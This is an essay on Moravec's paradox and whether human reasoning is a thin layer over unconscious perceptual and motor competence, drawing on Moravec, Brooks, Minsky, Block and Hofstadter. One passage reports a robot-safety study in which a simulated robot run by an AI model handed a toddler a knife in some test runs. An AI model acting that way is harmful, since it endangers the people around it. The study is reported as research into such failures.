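# Is Human Reasoning a Thin Layer? Hard and Shallow Abilities, Unconscious Competence and the Difficulty of General Intelligence

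## What "hard", "shallow" and "layer" mean here

Deliberate reasoning is the slow, step-by-step thinking that a person can attend to and usually report, such as working out a sum, planning a chess move or checking a proof. It feels difficult, yet computers became good at large parts of it very early. William Shanks, an English amateur mathematician, spent years calculating pi by hand and had 707 decimal places by 1873, but all those after the 527th were wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any clerk. Seeing and moving feel effortless to people, but machines took much longer to become good at them. A one-year-old who crawls into a strange room sees at a glance where the floor is, what is solid and what might be worth grabbing, and engineers needed decades to build a machine that could do anything close to this. As late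 as June 2026, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported as news that a robot in a model apartment in Wuhan had fetched bread, heated some chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. This pattern, in which tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines and the reverse, is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

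Moravec and others concluded from it that deliberate human reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top of old competence that works mostly without awareness. Some writers extend this view to consciousness, and others think the view is badly wrong about the mind. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it is about words. "Hard", "shallow" and "layer" each have several meanings, and an argument that switches from one meaning to another can seem much stronger than it is.

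### Hard for whom

Google DeepMind researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains" when they wrote about AlphaGo, their Go-playing program. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked, "Challenging for whom?" The question applies to any claim that a task is hard, because "hard" can mean that the task feels effortful to the person doing it, that it takes an engineer a lot of work to make a machine do it, or that evolution was unlikely to produce a creature that can do it.

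How much effort a task seems to take is probably the worst guide to how much work it contains. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) offers an explanation for why office work is so tiring. Our ancestors survived by noticing things, but a clerk adding up a column of numbers has to ignore the feel of the paper, voices in the corridor and trouble at home. A gatherer could drop a berry and lose little, whereas one missed digit makes the whole sum wrong. On Moravec's account, the clerk's exhaustion therefore comes mainly from suppressing the rest of the mind, and very little comes from the arithmetic. He offers no measurements to support this, and it may be no more than a good story. Still, it is reason enough not to infer that a tiring task is complicated, since a task can also tire people because the brain is poorly suited to it.

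How hard a task is for an engineer can be measured in years of research, money and computing power, and it depends on the tools available at the time. It may not match the effort a person feels, even when the task is entirely physical. Sprinting tires a person more than folding towels, yet humanoid robots can already sprint and box, while The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats laundry as the real test.

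How hard a task is also depends on what counts as having done it. *BabyVision* (2026), a set of visual tests of abilities that children have before they can talk, cites earlier work in which AI models scored 42.9% on an exam of expert-level questions about images without seeing the images. A high score on such an exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can see. In *KidVis* (2026), which leaves less room for book knowledge, children of six and seven averaged 95 out of 100 on basic visual skills such as tracking, while GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, averaged 40. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller.

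An ability is hard for evolution if rerunning history from the same start would seldom produce it in time. The extreme case is a hard step, an evolutionary transition so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Moravec places clerical procedures within the last ten millennia, the social instincts behind village life in the several million years before that, and the machinery of perception and movement in a vertebrate lineage that goes back hundreds of millions of years. These dates alone cannot establish how hard each ability was to evolve, because a trait can take a very long time if it needs many small, likely changes, or arrive late if it needs a single unlikely one. Long multiplication was invented, but the capacity to invent and learn such things evolved. It is much harder to determine how improbable that capacity was than how old it is.

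### Four ways to be shallow

"Shallow" is, if anything, more ambiguous than "hard". It can mean that an ability needs little computation, uses a simple method, arose recently, or has nothing further beneath it.

It is easy to confuse a simple method with one that needs little computation. Allen Newell (1983), one of the founders of AI research, reports that by 1975 successful chess programs were examining about a million positions per move in tournament play. Yet a child could follow their basic method, which is to try moves, try the replies, score the results and pick the best. The opposite case is a program that would need little computation but that nobody has worked out how to write. Moravec describes a trade-off between computation and insight. Copying a brain neuron by neuron would take good models of neurons, a wiring diagram and enormous computing power, but no great insight into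 how the brain thinks. Reproducing only what larger blocks of the brain achieve would take much less computing but far more cleverness, perhaps "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses".

Long multiplication is shallow in most of these ways. To multiply 47 by 36, we start with 47 times 6. Six times 7 is 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. Six times 4 is 24, and adding the carried 4 makes 28, which gives 282. Multiplying 47 by 3 in the same way and shifting the result one place gives 1,410, and the total is 1,692. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² of these one-digit products, so two ten-digit numbers take a hundred, plus the additions, which is very little work for a machine. The instructions also fit on a postcard, and the method is a recent invention.

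Whether arithmetic depends on other abilities varies with who or what is doing it. In Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator, a few cogwheels do all the work of addition, with no other abilities involved. A schoolchild doing multiplication has to recognize a 7 in bad handwriting, remember the carried 4, control the pencil, and recall "42" without knowing how the answer came to mind. Moravec thinks people read digits with the same faculty they once used to pick out berries and mushrooms.

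Face recognition is nearly the opposite case. By Moravec's account, dozens of neurons at each of about a million points on the retina detect whether an edge is present, roughly ten times a second, and the ten billion neurons of the visual cortex then process the result further. This perceptual machinery is old, and nobody can work out its method by introspection. Yet recognizing your mother feels very shallow, because you know who she is as soon as you look at her.

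Brain damage can evidently separate matching a face from knowing whose it is, though a healthy person experiences the two as a single act. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block describes LH, a Harvard undergraduate who could no longer recognise his mother after a car accident, and whose girlfriend wore a special ribbon so that he would know her. Shown a photograph of a face, LH could still find the same person among five other photographs almost as well as anybody, despite changes of lighting, angle and expression. Some other patients with this condition, prosopagnosia, insist that a face is unfamiliar but are very good at guessing which of two names belongs to it.

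"Simple method" is ambiguous for machines that learn, because the learning procedure can be shallow even when the resulting skill is not. Face-recognition software learns from examples, using a procedure that can be written out in about a page. The procedure produces a network of millions of numbers that nobody can read as a method. A writer who calls such a system simple or complex may mean either the learning procedure or the finished skill.

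### What rests on what

Calling reasoning a layer implies that it depends on abilities beneath it, which can work without it. The usual picture puts unconscious competence at the bottom, meaning skilled processing whose steps a person cannot observe or report. This includes sensorimotor competence, which handles perception and movement. It also includes finding a word, hearing that a sentence is ungrammatical, and guessing the next digit in a long division, which Moravec attributes to a sense of proportion that our ancestors perhaps used for sharing out food. Deliberate reasoning comes above unconscious competence. Awareness with report, which is noticing something and being able to say so, goes at the top, although it is not obvious that it belongs in the same stack.

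Some evidence fits this picture well. Block recounts the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's observations of epileptic patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano through a seizure, mechanically and reportedly without any consciousness. Reasoning, in turn, can depend on perception, as when people proving theorems in geometry rely heavily on their ability to see lines, shapes and symmetries.

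But people may depend on an ability for a task that can be done without it, as Pascal's cogwheels show for addition. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five current Claude models, made by Anthropic, in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then at the controls of a simulated robot. In the written versions, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so we should not expect this rate in real kitchens. The results suggest that a machine can have sound verbal judgement with rather little sensorimotor competence beneath it, and that this judgement is then of limited use when the machine has to act in a room.

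### Experience and access

"Consciousness" also has two senses that need separating, and Block's paper is the standard source for the distinction. Phenomenal consciousness is experience: there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it. A state is access conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in speech. Block gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow for access consciousness in chimpanzees. His word for "ready" is "poised", which the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes to mean a kind of disposition. So a person can have access to a fact without using it at that moment.

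Experience and access go together in ordinary life, so Block has to look for cases where one occurs without the other. People with blindsight, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some can reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. On the usual reading they lack both experience and access, because they can use the information to guess but not as a premise in reasoning. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself to guess, and who comes to know that a line is there while still seeing nothing. He would have access without experience, though Block grants that no such patient seems to exist.

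Block's example of experience without access is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. He says the person heard the drill all along but gained access only at noon. This is persuasive, but the only evidence about the time before noon is the report the person gives afterwards, when they already have access. The Open University teaches the distinction between experience and access as contentious, which seems fair.

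Reasoning and consciousness are therefore different candidates for the thin layer. Access consciousness is closely tied to reasoning, since it partly consists in information being available for reasoning, but a chimpanzee might have access to what it sees without ever working through an argument. Phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself, is less closely tied to reasoning. Theories of consciousness disagree about whether experiences such as pain are extremely old or experience itself evolved late, and evidence that reasoning is recent does not settle the question.

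### Why AI began with chess

AI research began with chess, checkers and logical proofs, a choice that looks fairly natural in Newell's history of the field. The founders saw the computer as a machine for manipulating symbols, and a chess position or a logical formula is already an arrangement of symbols, with rules for the permitted steps and a clear test of success. That suits heuristic search, in which a program tries possible steps and uses rules of thumb to decide which to try next. Homes lack this clear structure, and *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) still describes them as cluttered, unpredictable places where automation has struggled. Chess and proofs also looked like tasks that required intelligence, whereas recognising letters or speech seemed trivial by comparison and was left to engineers who modelled signals and networks of neurons. Mitchell quotes Herbert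 Simon, Newell's collaborator, as saying that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". By 1965 the symbolic researchers and the engineers had split into separate fields, and by 1971 a leading AI conference had resolved to take no more papers purely on pattern recognition.

Newell wrote that this split gave rise to a "myth" that it was "relatively easy to automate man's higher reasoning functions" and very difficult to automate recognition and the other things people share with animals. The myth led easily to the view that recognition is the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving an add-on. Newell was dismissing something very close to the thin-layer view, five years before Moravec's best-known statement of the paradox. He was hardly neutral, having helped write the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved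 theorems, and he does not argue the point at length. But his observation that each camp worked on the tasks its own kind of system could most easily approach deserves an answer. Reasoning may have looked easy to the people working on it because they had chosen tools suited to it.

The same history contains evidence against him. Programs from his own camp could play checkers and solve calculus problems but could not manage the "presumably trivial" tasks of common sense, so the contrast was not just an effect of the tools. But it is unclear whether a program that examines a million positions per move had automated *human* reasoning or had used a different method.

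### Four views of reasoning

The thin-layer view is that deliberate reasoning is a small, recent addition that works only because of older unconscious competence. The psychologist Nick Chater's flat-mind view is that no beliefs, motives or thoughts lie beneath the conscious ones. Defenders of the deep-reasoning view think human reasoning is a distinct and difficult achievement that perception and action do not explain. The cultural view is that people learn from one another much of what separates their reasoning from ape cognition, rather than being born with it.

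These four views disagree about matters of fact. If people keep working on a problem while their attention is elsewhere, Chater would need to explain how. If deliberate thought uses a lot of brain tissue, it is hard to call it thin in the computational sense. Reasoning may have appeared late because it was easy once the foundations were in place, because it was a fluke, or because it needed a culture to pass it on. Machines have now acquired many human abilities in a definite order, so we can ask whether that order matches what any of the four views would predict, and whether the reasoning of language models is itself a thin layer over what they learned from human writing.

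## The case that reasoning is a thin, recent layer

The best-known statement of the thin-layer view is a paragraph in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, reprinted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay critical of his ideas. Moravec argues that the large sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it. He calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and says it works only because this older, more powerful and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. He describes people as "prodigious olympians" at seeing and moving, so good that they make difficult things look easy. Abstract thought, in his view, is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which people have not yet mastered. He thinks it is not very hard in itself and only seems hard when we do it.

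He had been working towards this view for years, mostly by trying to get robots across rooms.

### Lessons from slow robots

Reasoning must have looked like the easy part to early researchers trying to make machines see. *Mobile Robots* (Moravec, 1984) describes the Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels that a large computer drove by remote control. It moved a metre at a time and needed about fifteen minutes of calculation before each move, so crossing a large room took five hours. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970, was better at planning than at seeing. Its planning program, STRIPS, could plan to push a block off a platform by finding a wedge, pushing it against the platform and driving up it. But Shakey took about an hour to find a block and a ramp, even in a simple scene with clean walls and a few large, smooth objects. Meanwhile, other AI programs had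 played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people "almost on the first try", though only in narrow domains.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our senses and muscle control have been developing for a billion years and common-sense reasoning for perhaps a million, whereas "really high level, deep, thinking is little more than a parlor trick". People developed it culturally over a few thousand years, and those who learn it do so largely against their natures. He compared such thinking to Samuel Johnson's dancing dog, which is surprising because it can dance at all.

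The 1984 version allows only a few thousand years, very little time for evolution to build new brain machinery. On that version, a mathematician differs from a forager mainly in what other people have taught them, which is close to the cultural view. The 1988 version's hundred thousand years leaves more room for a biological change.

Moravec argues that high-level thought is a trick we perform badly, despite our large brains, because our neurons are not wired for it. An average computer in 1984 could add a million large numbers a second. He estimated that one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rearranged as an adding circuit, could add a thousand a second. The whole brain, rewired this way, could then do a hundred billion sums a second, 100,000 times as many as the computer. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec returns to the idea and calls longhand calculation a "wacky new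 stunt", in which it takes tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second.

So our slowness at sums may be due to how poorly the brain's wiring suits arithmetic, and is very little guide to how much computation arithmetic requires. That seems right for addition, because engineers know how to build an adder and can count its parts. It is less obviously right for finding a proof or planning a career, since nobody can point to a small circuit that would do either in a better-organised brain.

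Moravec also had a reason to think that intelligence grows out of perception and movement. In an appendix to his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot*, Moravec (1980) pointed out that nearly all animals with sharp eyes and complex nervous systems move about. He counted three cases: the line from fish to mammals, the birds, and the octopuses and squid. Octopuses are the most striking case because their last common ancestor with us was a worm-like creature with a few neurons, and most of their fellow molluscs are nearly blind, slow-moving shellfish. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl from various angles, then wraps some arms round it and pulls on the cork with another.

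He argues that a roaming animal keeps meeting new situations, which rewards general methods, whereas an animal fixed to a rock can live by a few specialised ones. Three cases are limited evidence, and neither octopuses nor crows have developed the ability to prove theorems. Mobility therefore explains at most the foundation, and what it took to add reasoning remains an open question.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compares human abilities to a landscape in which height stands for how good people are at something. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Improving computers are like a flood that covers the lowlands first. His essay *The Universal Robot* estimated that average computers of the time were a million times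 better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and related common sense.

### Ripples and puddles

Hans Moravec's 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles* gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts by arguing that paperwork such as bookkeeping needed no new mental faculty, because people could do it with skills they already had. In this account, a clerk handles a pencil as a hunter handled a stick, and a student learns to multiply by following instructions, as villagers learned to cook or make tents.

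But the rest of the mind interferes with a sum, as the tired clerk finds. Moravec uses the image of the title to explain this, comparing calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are possible only when the turbulence dies down. People calm the pool by concentrating hard, but never completely. Pascal's few cogwheels can beat a brain at addition because they hold only the surface information that the sum requires, so they have no turbulence to calm.

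He thinks the pool is also useful. In his view, its depths guide geometric proofs and even supply the wish to find them, and creative work owes more to "upwellings from the deep" than to overt procedure. In 1998 he had already described the mental steps behind good human chess and theorem proving as "complex and hidden". So a defender of the thin-layer view can accept that a grandmaster is doing something complex, and claim only that the part the grandmaster does deliberately, and could report, is a small part of the whole.

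Machines without such depths have still proved theorems and won at chess. Moravec answers that a huge search can sometimes replace a deep process. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of the early 1960s used large searches and coordinate arithmetic to match the visual intuition of a fair human geometer. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec calls such successes "isolated soundings" and says computers remain "shallow bowls". This explanation is plausible for Deep Blue, but it also makes the view harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any machine's success at reasoning to a search that happened to replace the missing depths.

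Moravec then asked how anyone could build the rest. Programmers can write down what they do consciously, but they cannot observe the processes underneath, which are also far bigger. Only a few bits of a problem reach consciousness, while billions of noisy signals are processed below it. Copying a nervous system would avoid the need for introspection, but Moravec doubted that this approach would succeed first, partly because, as Valentino Braitenberg put it, analysis is "uphill": it is usually easier to build a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to work out how an existing one does it.

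That leaves the route through perception and movement, which evolution has already taken once. Robot programs looked like muddy puddles in 2000 because they competed with people and animals at what people and animals do best. Reasoning programs were just as shallow but looked better, because people do reasoning tasks awkwardly and animals cannot do them at all. Moravec expected the puddles to deepen as engineers kept working on them. He asked "can pools be filled surface down?" because he doubted that reasoning programs would deepen too.

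We can test this by seeing whether engineers can start with explicit, verbal knowledge and work down to common sense, then to sight and touch. Moravec predicted that even comprehensive verbal common sense would continue to elude reasoning programs. He thought that Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write common sense down for a computer, would lack any visual or tactile understanding even if it succeeded. Repeated failure would support his view but would not prove the approach impossible. A machine that began with words and then became good at seeing and acting would count against him. Moravec was more careful about this than his metaphors suggest. He wrote that no human-scale intelligence we know of developed from conscious reasoning down, and that we do not really know how hard it would be.

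His own plan adds reasoning last. Robots would first get the flexibility of a lizard, then learn from reward like a mouse, then rehearse actions in a simulated world like a monkey. Engineers would then add reasoning programs, largely borrowed from traditional AI. This last step depends on the simulated world. A medical diagnosis program manipulates symbols that mean nothing until a person types in the symptoms and carries out the treatment, whereas a robot with a simulator could connect its symbols to physical things in both directions. If someone asked such a robot why there were candles on the table, it could consult its model of the house and reply that it put them there because its owner likes candlelit dinners.

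### Brooks and the robots without a reasoner

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the argument further than Moravec did. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) sets out a timeline of evolution. It dates the first single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million, mammals to 250 million and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. It puts farming at 19,000 years ago, writing at less than 5,000 and expert knowledge at a few hundred. Some of these dates are imprecise (farming is usually put nearer 12,000 years ago), but the argument depends only on the proportions. By these dates, humans have been around for less than a tenth of one percent of the history of life.

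Brooks infers that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason were fairly easy to add once animals could move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He calls these earlier abilities "the essence of being and reacting" and argues that they must be the harder part because they took most of evolutionary time to develop.

He also considers a rival explanation for the timetable, that things sped up because symbols had finally evolved. If so, symbols are the key invention, and AI researchers can skip the early stages and start with them. He replies that robots built around symbols performed worse than robots built around sensing and acting. He argues that without a carefully built connection to the world, a machine's symbols will not match its sensors and motors. This argument has some merit for the robots of the 1980s, but it does not explain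 why human history went as it did, and the timetable alone fits both explanations.

Brooks had a better argument, which is that researchers do the hard part themselves before the program starts. In a classic AI puzzle, a monkey has to reach some hanging bananas by moving a box. The program receives a description of the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what, and then it finds the plan. But somebody has already decided what matters. To tell whether the bananas are rotten, the program would need quite a different description. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks makes the same complaint about chairs. A program might be given only the fact that a person can sit or stand on a chair. That is enough to solve the puzzle, but only because the programmer has left out the many shapes, sizes and uses of real chairs. Brooks thinks this abstraction is the essence of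 intelligence. His other example is MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections expertly but had no model of what a human being is. If told that a patient with a ruptured aorta was losing a pint of blood a minute, it would look for a bacterial cause.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects to the thin-layer view, arguing that reasoning was never easy for machines because STRIPS and similar programs reasoned well only in closed, narrow domains and went wrong on real problems. Brooks would agree that the programs failed, but he would say that reasoning was the easy part and that they failed because nobody had given them the hard part, a way to get from the world to a usable description of it. The disagreement is then partly about whether choosing the description is part of reasoning, because if it is, reasoning is not simple.

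The robots that Brooks built have no central reasoner. In his "subsumption architecture", each layer of the program connects sensing directly to action, and engineers add new layers on top without rebuilding the old ones. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three:

- The lowest layer kept it from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object, with a strength proportional to 1/*r*² at distance *r*, so that a wall one metre away pushed four times as hard as a wall two metres away. Allen added up the pushes and moved accordingly, and it stopped if something was right in front of it.
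- The next layer made it wander, by picking a random direction every ten seconds or so and adding this to the pushes.
- The top layer looked for distant places and tried to head for them, overriding the urge to wander.

Allen's top layer, which directed the robot toward a destination, never had full control. Obstacle avoidance kept running beneath it and changing the robot's path, so the top layer had to measure where the robot had actually gone and send corrections. Two later robots, the toy cars Tom and Jerry, ran a three-layer program on a single chip with 256 logic gates. No part of the program contained the goal of following at a safe distance, but the cars chased moving objects without hitting them because one layer drove the car forward and a lower one stopped it.

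Moravec had imagined something similar in 1984, in an example that shows how a plan depends on lower layers. A robot is told to fetch a cup from behind the third door along a corridor. Garish posters and bad light keep it from detecting the second door, so it miscounts and heads through the fourth, which leads to a stairwell. A separate process that has been checking for drops then takes over and backs the robot away from the stairs. The plan failed because the robot missed a door, not because its logic was wrong, and the process that saved the robot used no information about the errand.

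The robots Allen, Tom and Jerry showed that purposeful-looking behaviour can need very little machinery and no explicit plan. They did not show that reason is simple once such behaviour is in place, because none of them reasoned. Brooks and Moravec also disagree about what the lower layers contain. Brooks found that the need for traditional symbolic representations "soon fades entirely", since a robot can look at the world instead of storing a model of it. Moravec spent years getting robots to build detailed three-dimensional maps, and expected reasoning to work on top of such models.

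### What introspection leaves out

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came to a similar view by trying to get a machine to play with toy blocks. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert set out at MIT to combine a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer. This took several years and hundreds of small programs, as he recounts in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. The machine had to find the edges of blocks, recognise its own hand, move without hitting anything, and check at each step that what it had planned had happened. It even had to be kept from taking blocks out of the tower it was building, which no adult would think of as a problem. Minsky and his students found that many such everyday problems were much more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard.

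Another section, *Uncommon Sense*, compares this with early expert programs. Neither the Logic Theorist nor a 1961 program that solved college-level calculus problems contained more than a hundred or so facts, most of them rather similar. A child building a house of blocks has to know about shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and keep track of what it is doing. Minsky argues that each type of knowledge needs its own form of representation and its own skills for using it. A specialist has to develop only one such set and can then add more facts of the same sort fairly easily, whereas common sense requires many sets and a way of managing them all.

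Minsky thinks block-building seems simple to us because "we're least aware of what our minds do best". We learned these skills in infancy and have forgotten learning them, and we have since built so many others on top that we can no longer say how the early ones work. He also thinks that the processes we associate with consciousness come into play mainly when other systems start to fail, so we tend to be more aware of simple processes that work badly than of complicated ones that work well. For example, we notice our balance on ice but hardly ever on dry pavement.

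If this is right, someone who judges a task's difficulty by introspection is relying on a biased sample of its steps. We notice carrying a digit in long multiplication because it is slow and unreliable, but we recognise the digit too easily to notice doing so. Counting only the steps we notice would make the arithmetic seem harder than the recognition. Minsky's experience with the robot is better evidence, because a programmer has to supply every step, including those that no one notices.

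The same point counts against using introspection to show that reasoning is shallow. When we reason, we are aware of a few steps, but we may be unaware of what suggested them or ruled out the alternatives. Feeling effort does not show that a process is simple, since it could be both complicated and unreliable.

Minsky has a broader view than Moravec of what lies beneath the thin layer. He claims in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of our greatest thinkers. He conjectures that a genius differs mainly in having learned better ways to learn, perhaps through some accident of childhood. This makes exceptional thought a thin addition to ordinary thought. But he counts planning, generalising and making abstractions among the abilities that all ordinary people have, and says that computers had so far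 shown little of them. Much of his foundation is therefore what other people would call reasoning, so his argument supports the importance of common sense better than the idea that reason is a thin layer over perception and movement.

### Four claims that can come apart

The thin-layer view usually combines four claims, none of which follows from the others: deliberate reasoning is recent; it takes little further work once the older abilities exist; in people, it depends on those abilities; and nobody can build it before building them.

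Someone could accept every date in Brooks's timetable and still think that reasoning was hard to evolve, because symbols were a rare and difficult invention. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* accepts that reasoning is new and builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, but suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without all that infrastructure. If so, reasoning's dependence on older abilities is a reason to think it is hard to build, because anyone who wants to build it has to build those abilities too.

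Human reasoning's dependence on older abilities also doesn't settle what a machine needs. Deep Blue had no eyes or hands, and Kasparov reported sensing an "alien intelligence" in its play. Chess may be a special case, because its rules supply a complete description of the board, so a program doesn't have to do the abstraction that Brooks thought was the hard part. If so, the fourth claim depends on the task. Perhaps nobody can build a household robot by starting with reasoning, while a machine for proving theorems needs nothing like a body.

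Moravec held the fourth claim only tentatively. In 1984 he called the route through mobile robots "the surest bet", but he thought traditional programs might reach common sense and perception from the other direction as computers grew more powerful. He wrote that the two approaches would most likely meet in the middle.

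## The case that the mind is shallower than it feels

Moravec compared reasoning to ripples on a deep pool, but two other thinkers question how deep the mind is. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, came to fear that the mind was far shallower than he had believed, because a fairly simple computer program had composed music that moved him. Nick Chater argues that the mind is flat, meaning that it has no hidden beliefs, motives or thoughts.

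### Hofstadter and the mazurka

Hofstadter's 1979 book about minds, music and mathematics, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, included some guesses about what machines would do. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis quotes his guess that any chess program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Hofstadter was more scornful about music. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he recalls calling the idea that a cheap music box might soon produce new Chopin "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit".

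In 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program that the composer David Cope had written. Hofstadter had revered Chopin all his life and felt certain that nobody could fool him. He played the piece several times and was "truly shaken", because despite a few glitches it sounded nostalgic, slightly Polish and not at all plagiarised.

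Cope had started on the program in the early 1980s, when he was stuck on an opera. UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?*, an announcement of a debate between the two men, lists the program's steps. A user carefully selects pieces by one composer with similar tempos, ranges and orchestration. EMI analyses them, picks out the composer's "signatures", breaks the music into components and recombines these into a new piece that keeps the signatures.

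Hofstadter shortens this to "chop up" and "reassemble". Two constraints keep the result from being a jumble. Locally, each voice must flow from note to note much as voices do in the source pieces. Globally, each fragment must go in a position like the one it had in its source piece. He compares this to a jigsaw, where a piece must fit its neighbours' edges and make sense in the picture. Either constraint might be unimpressive alone, but together they rule out most bad arrangements.

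At his lectures, Hofstadter played a handful of short two-voice pieces, some by Bach and some by EMI, and asked the audience which were which. About a third usually got the Bach wrong. This result is better for EMI than it sounds, because some of the correct answers could have been guesses. Suppose there had been just two pieces, and only a third of listeners could tell them apart. The rest would guess, and half of them would be right, so 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3 of the audience would answer correctly, which is about what Hofstadter found.

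Composition and theory faculty at the Eastman School of Music heard two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by the computer program EMI, and nearly all of them mixed up which was which. Guessing would have split them roughly evenly, so they probably heard a real difference and wrongly took it as a sign of a human composer. But this was a single test with one pair of pieces, and it may have compared a good EMI mazurka with a minor one by Chopin.

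Hofstadter had long accepted that people are machines, but it upset him that a mechanism "thousands if not millions of times simpler" than a brain might produce music he had always taken as a message from one soul to another. In his gloomier moods he concluded that Chopin, music or the human mind was a lot shallower than he had thought. The last was the worst, because it would mean that a few chips could produce such music without the brain's 100 billion neurons and without ever having lived, suffered or loved anyone.

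### From chess to language models

After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter kept his high opinion of thought by lowering his opinion of chess. The Spokesman-Review quoted him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Many others defended human intelligence by denying that Deep Blue was intelligent, and McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, remarked on how many people were rushing to offer that reassurance.

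Hofstadter cared too much about music to treat it the same way. UC Santa Cruz reported that in his debate with Cope, he suggested that EMI, Cope's composing program, lacked a "motivating core" of emotion and desire, which people acquire from a lifetime in the world. But he also wondered whether composing was as profound as he had imagined.

Language models pushed him further. In a 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said they made him feel that the human mind was perhaps not so "impenetrably complex" as he had once thought. He was astonished that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. (A language model adds each word it produces to its own input, so there is a loop in the process as a whole, though not within a single pass.)

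Yet Hofstadter kept finding language models' writing empty. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, wrote an explanation in his voice of why he wrote his famous book. He called it "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). He told a reader in a letter, reprinted in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, that chatbots' talk about consciousness was glib recombination of the text they had absorbed. But he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that today's AI as a whole still frightened him. These views are consistent, since a system can be powerful without being a self. They leave open whether AI's abilities show that minds are shallow or only that depth is easy to fake.

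Hofstadter's book had persuaded many readers that intelligence would depend on self-reference, or "strange loops". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into it. The models can discuss themselves because they learned to discuss everything. He grants that a loop might emerge during training, but doubts that anyone who had not grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about the models. This is a good argument against one theory of what intelligence requires, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires very little, because the finished skill may be far from simple, as with face-recognition software.

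### What a cheap performance proves

Hofstadter's fear depends on the inference that an ability is shallow if a simple mechanism can produce the same results. But EMI shows only that a fairly simple program can produce convincing mazurkas *if somebody gives it Chopin's mazurkas*. Similarly, a player piano can perform a difficult study without any musicianship, because a pianist's playing is already in the holes of the paper roll.

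This is inherited competence, meaning ability that a system gets by copying or learning from the products of human minds, without the process that first made them. EMI inherits less than a player piano does, since its pieces are new, but it still starts from phrases that Chopin found worth writing down, and a person picks which pieces go in. A fairer comparison might use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. EMI's code may be short, but the relevant length also includes the music it works from, which contains most of the information about Chopin's style.

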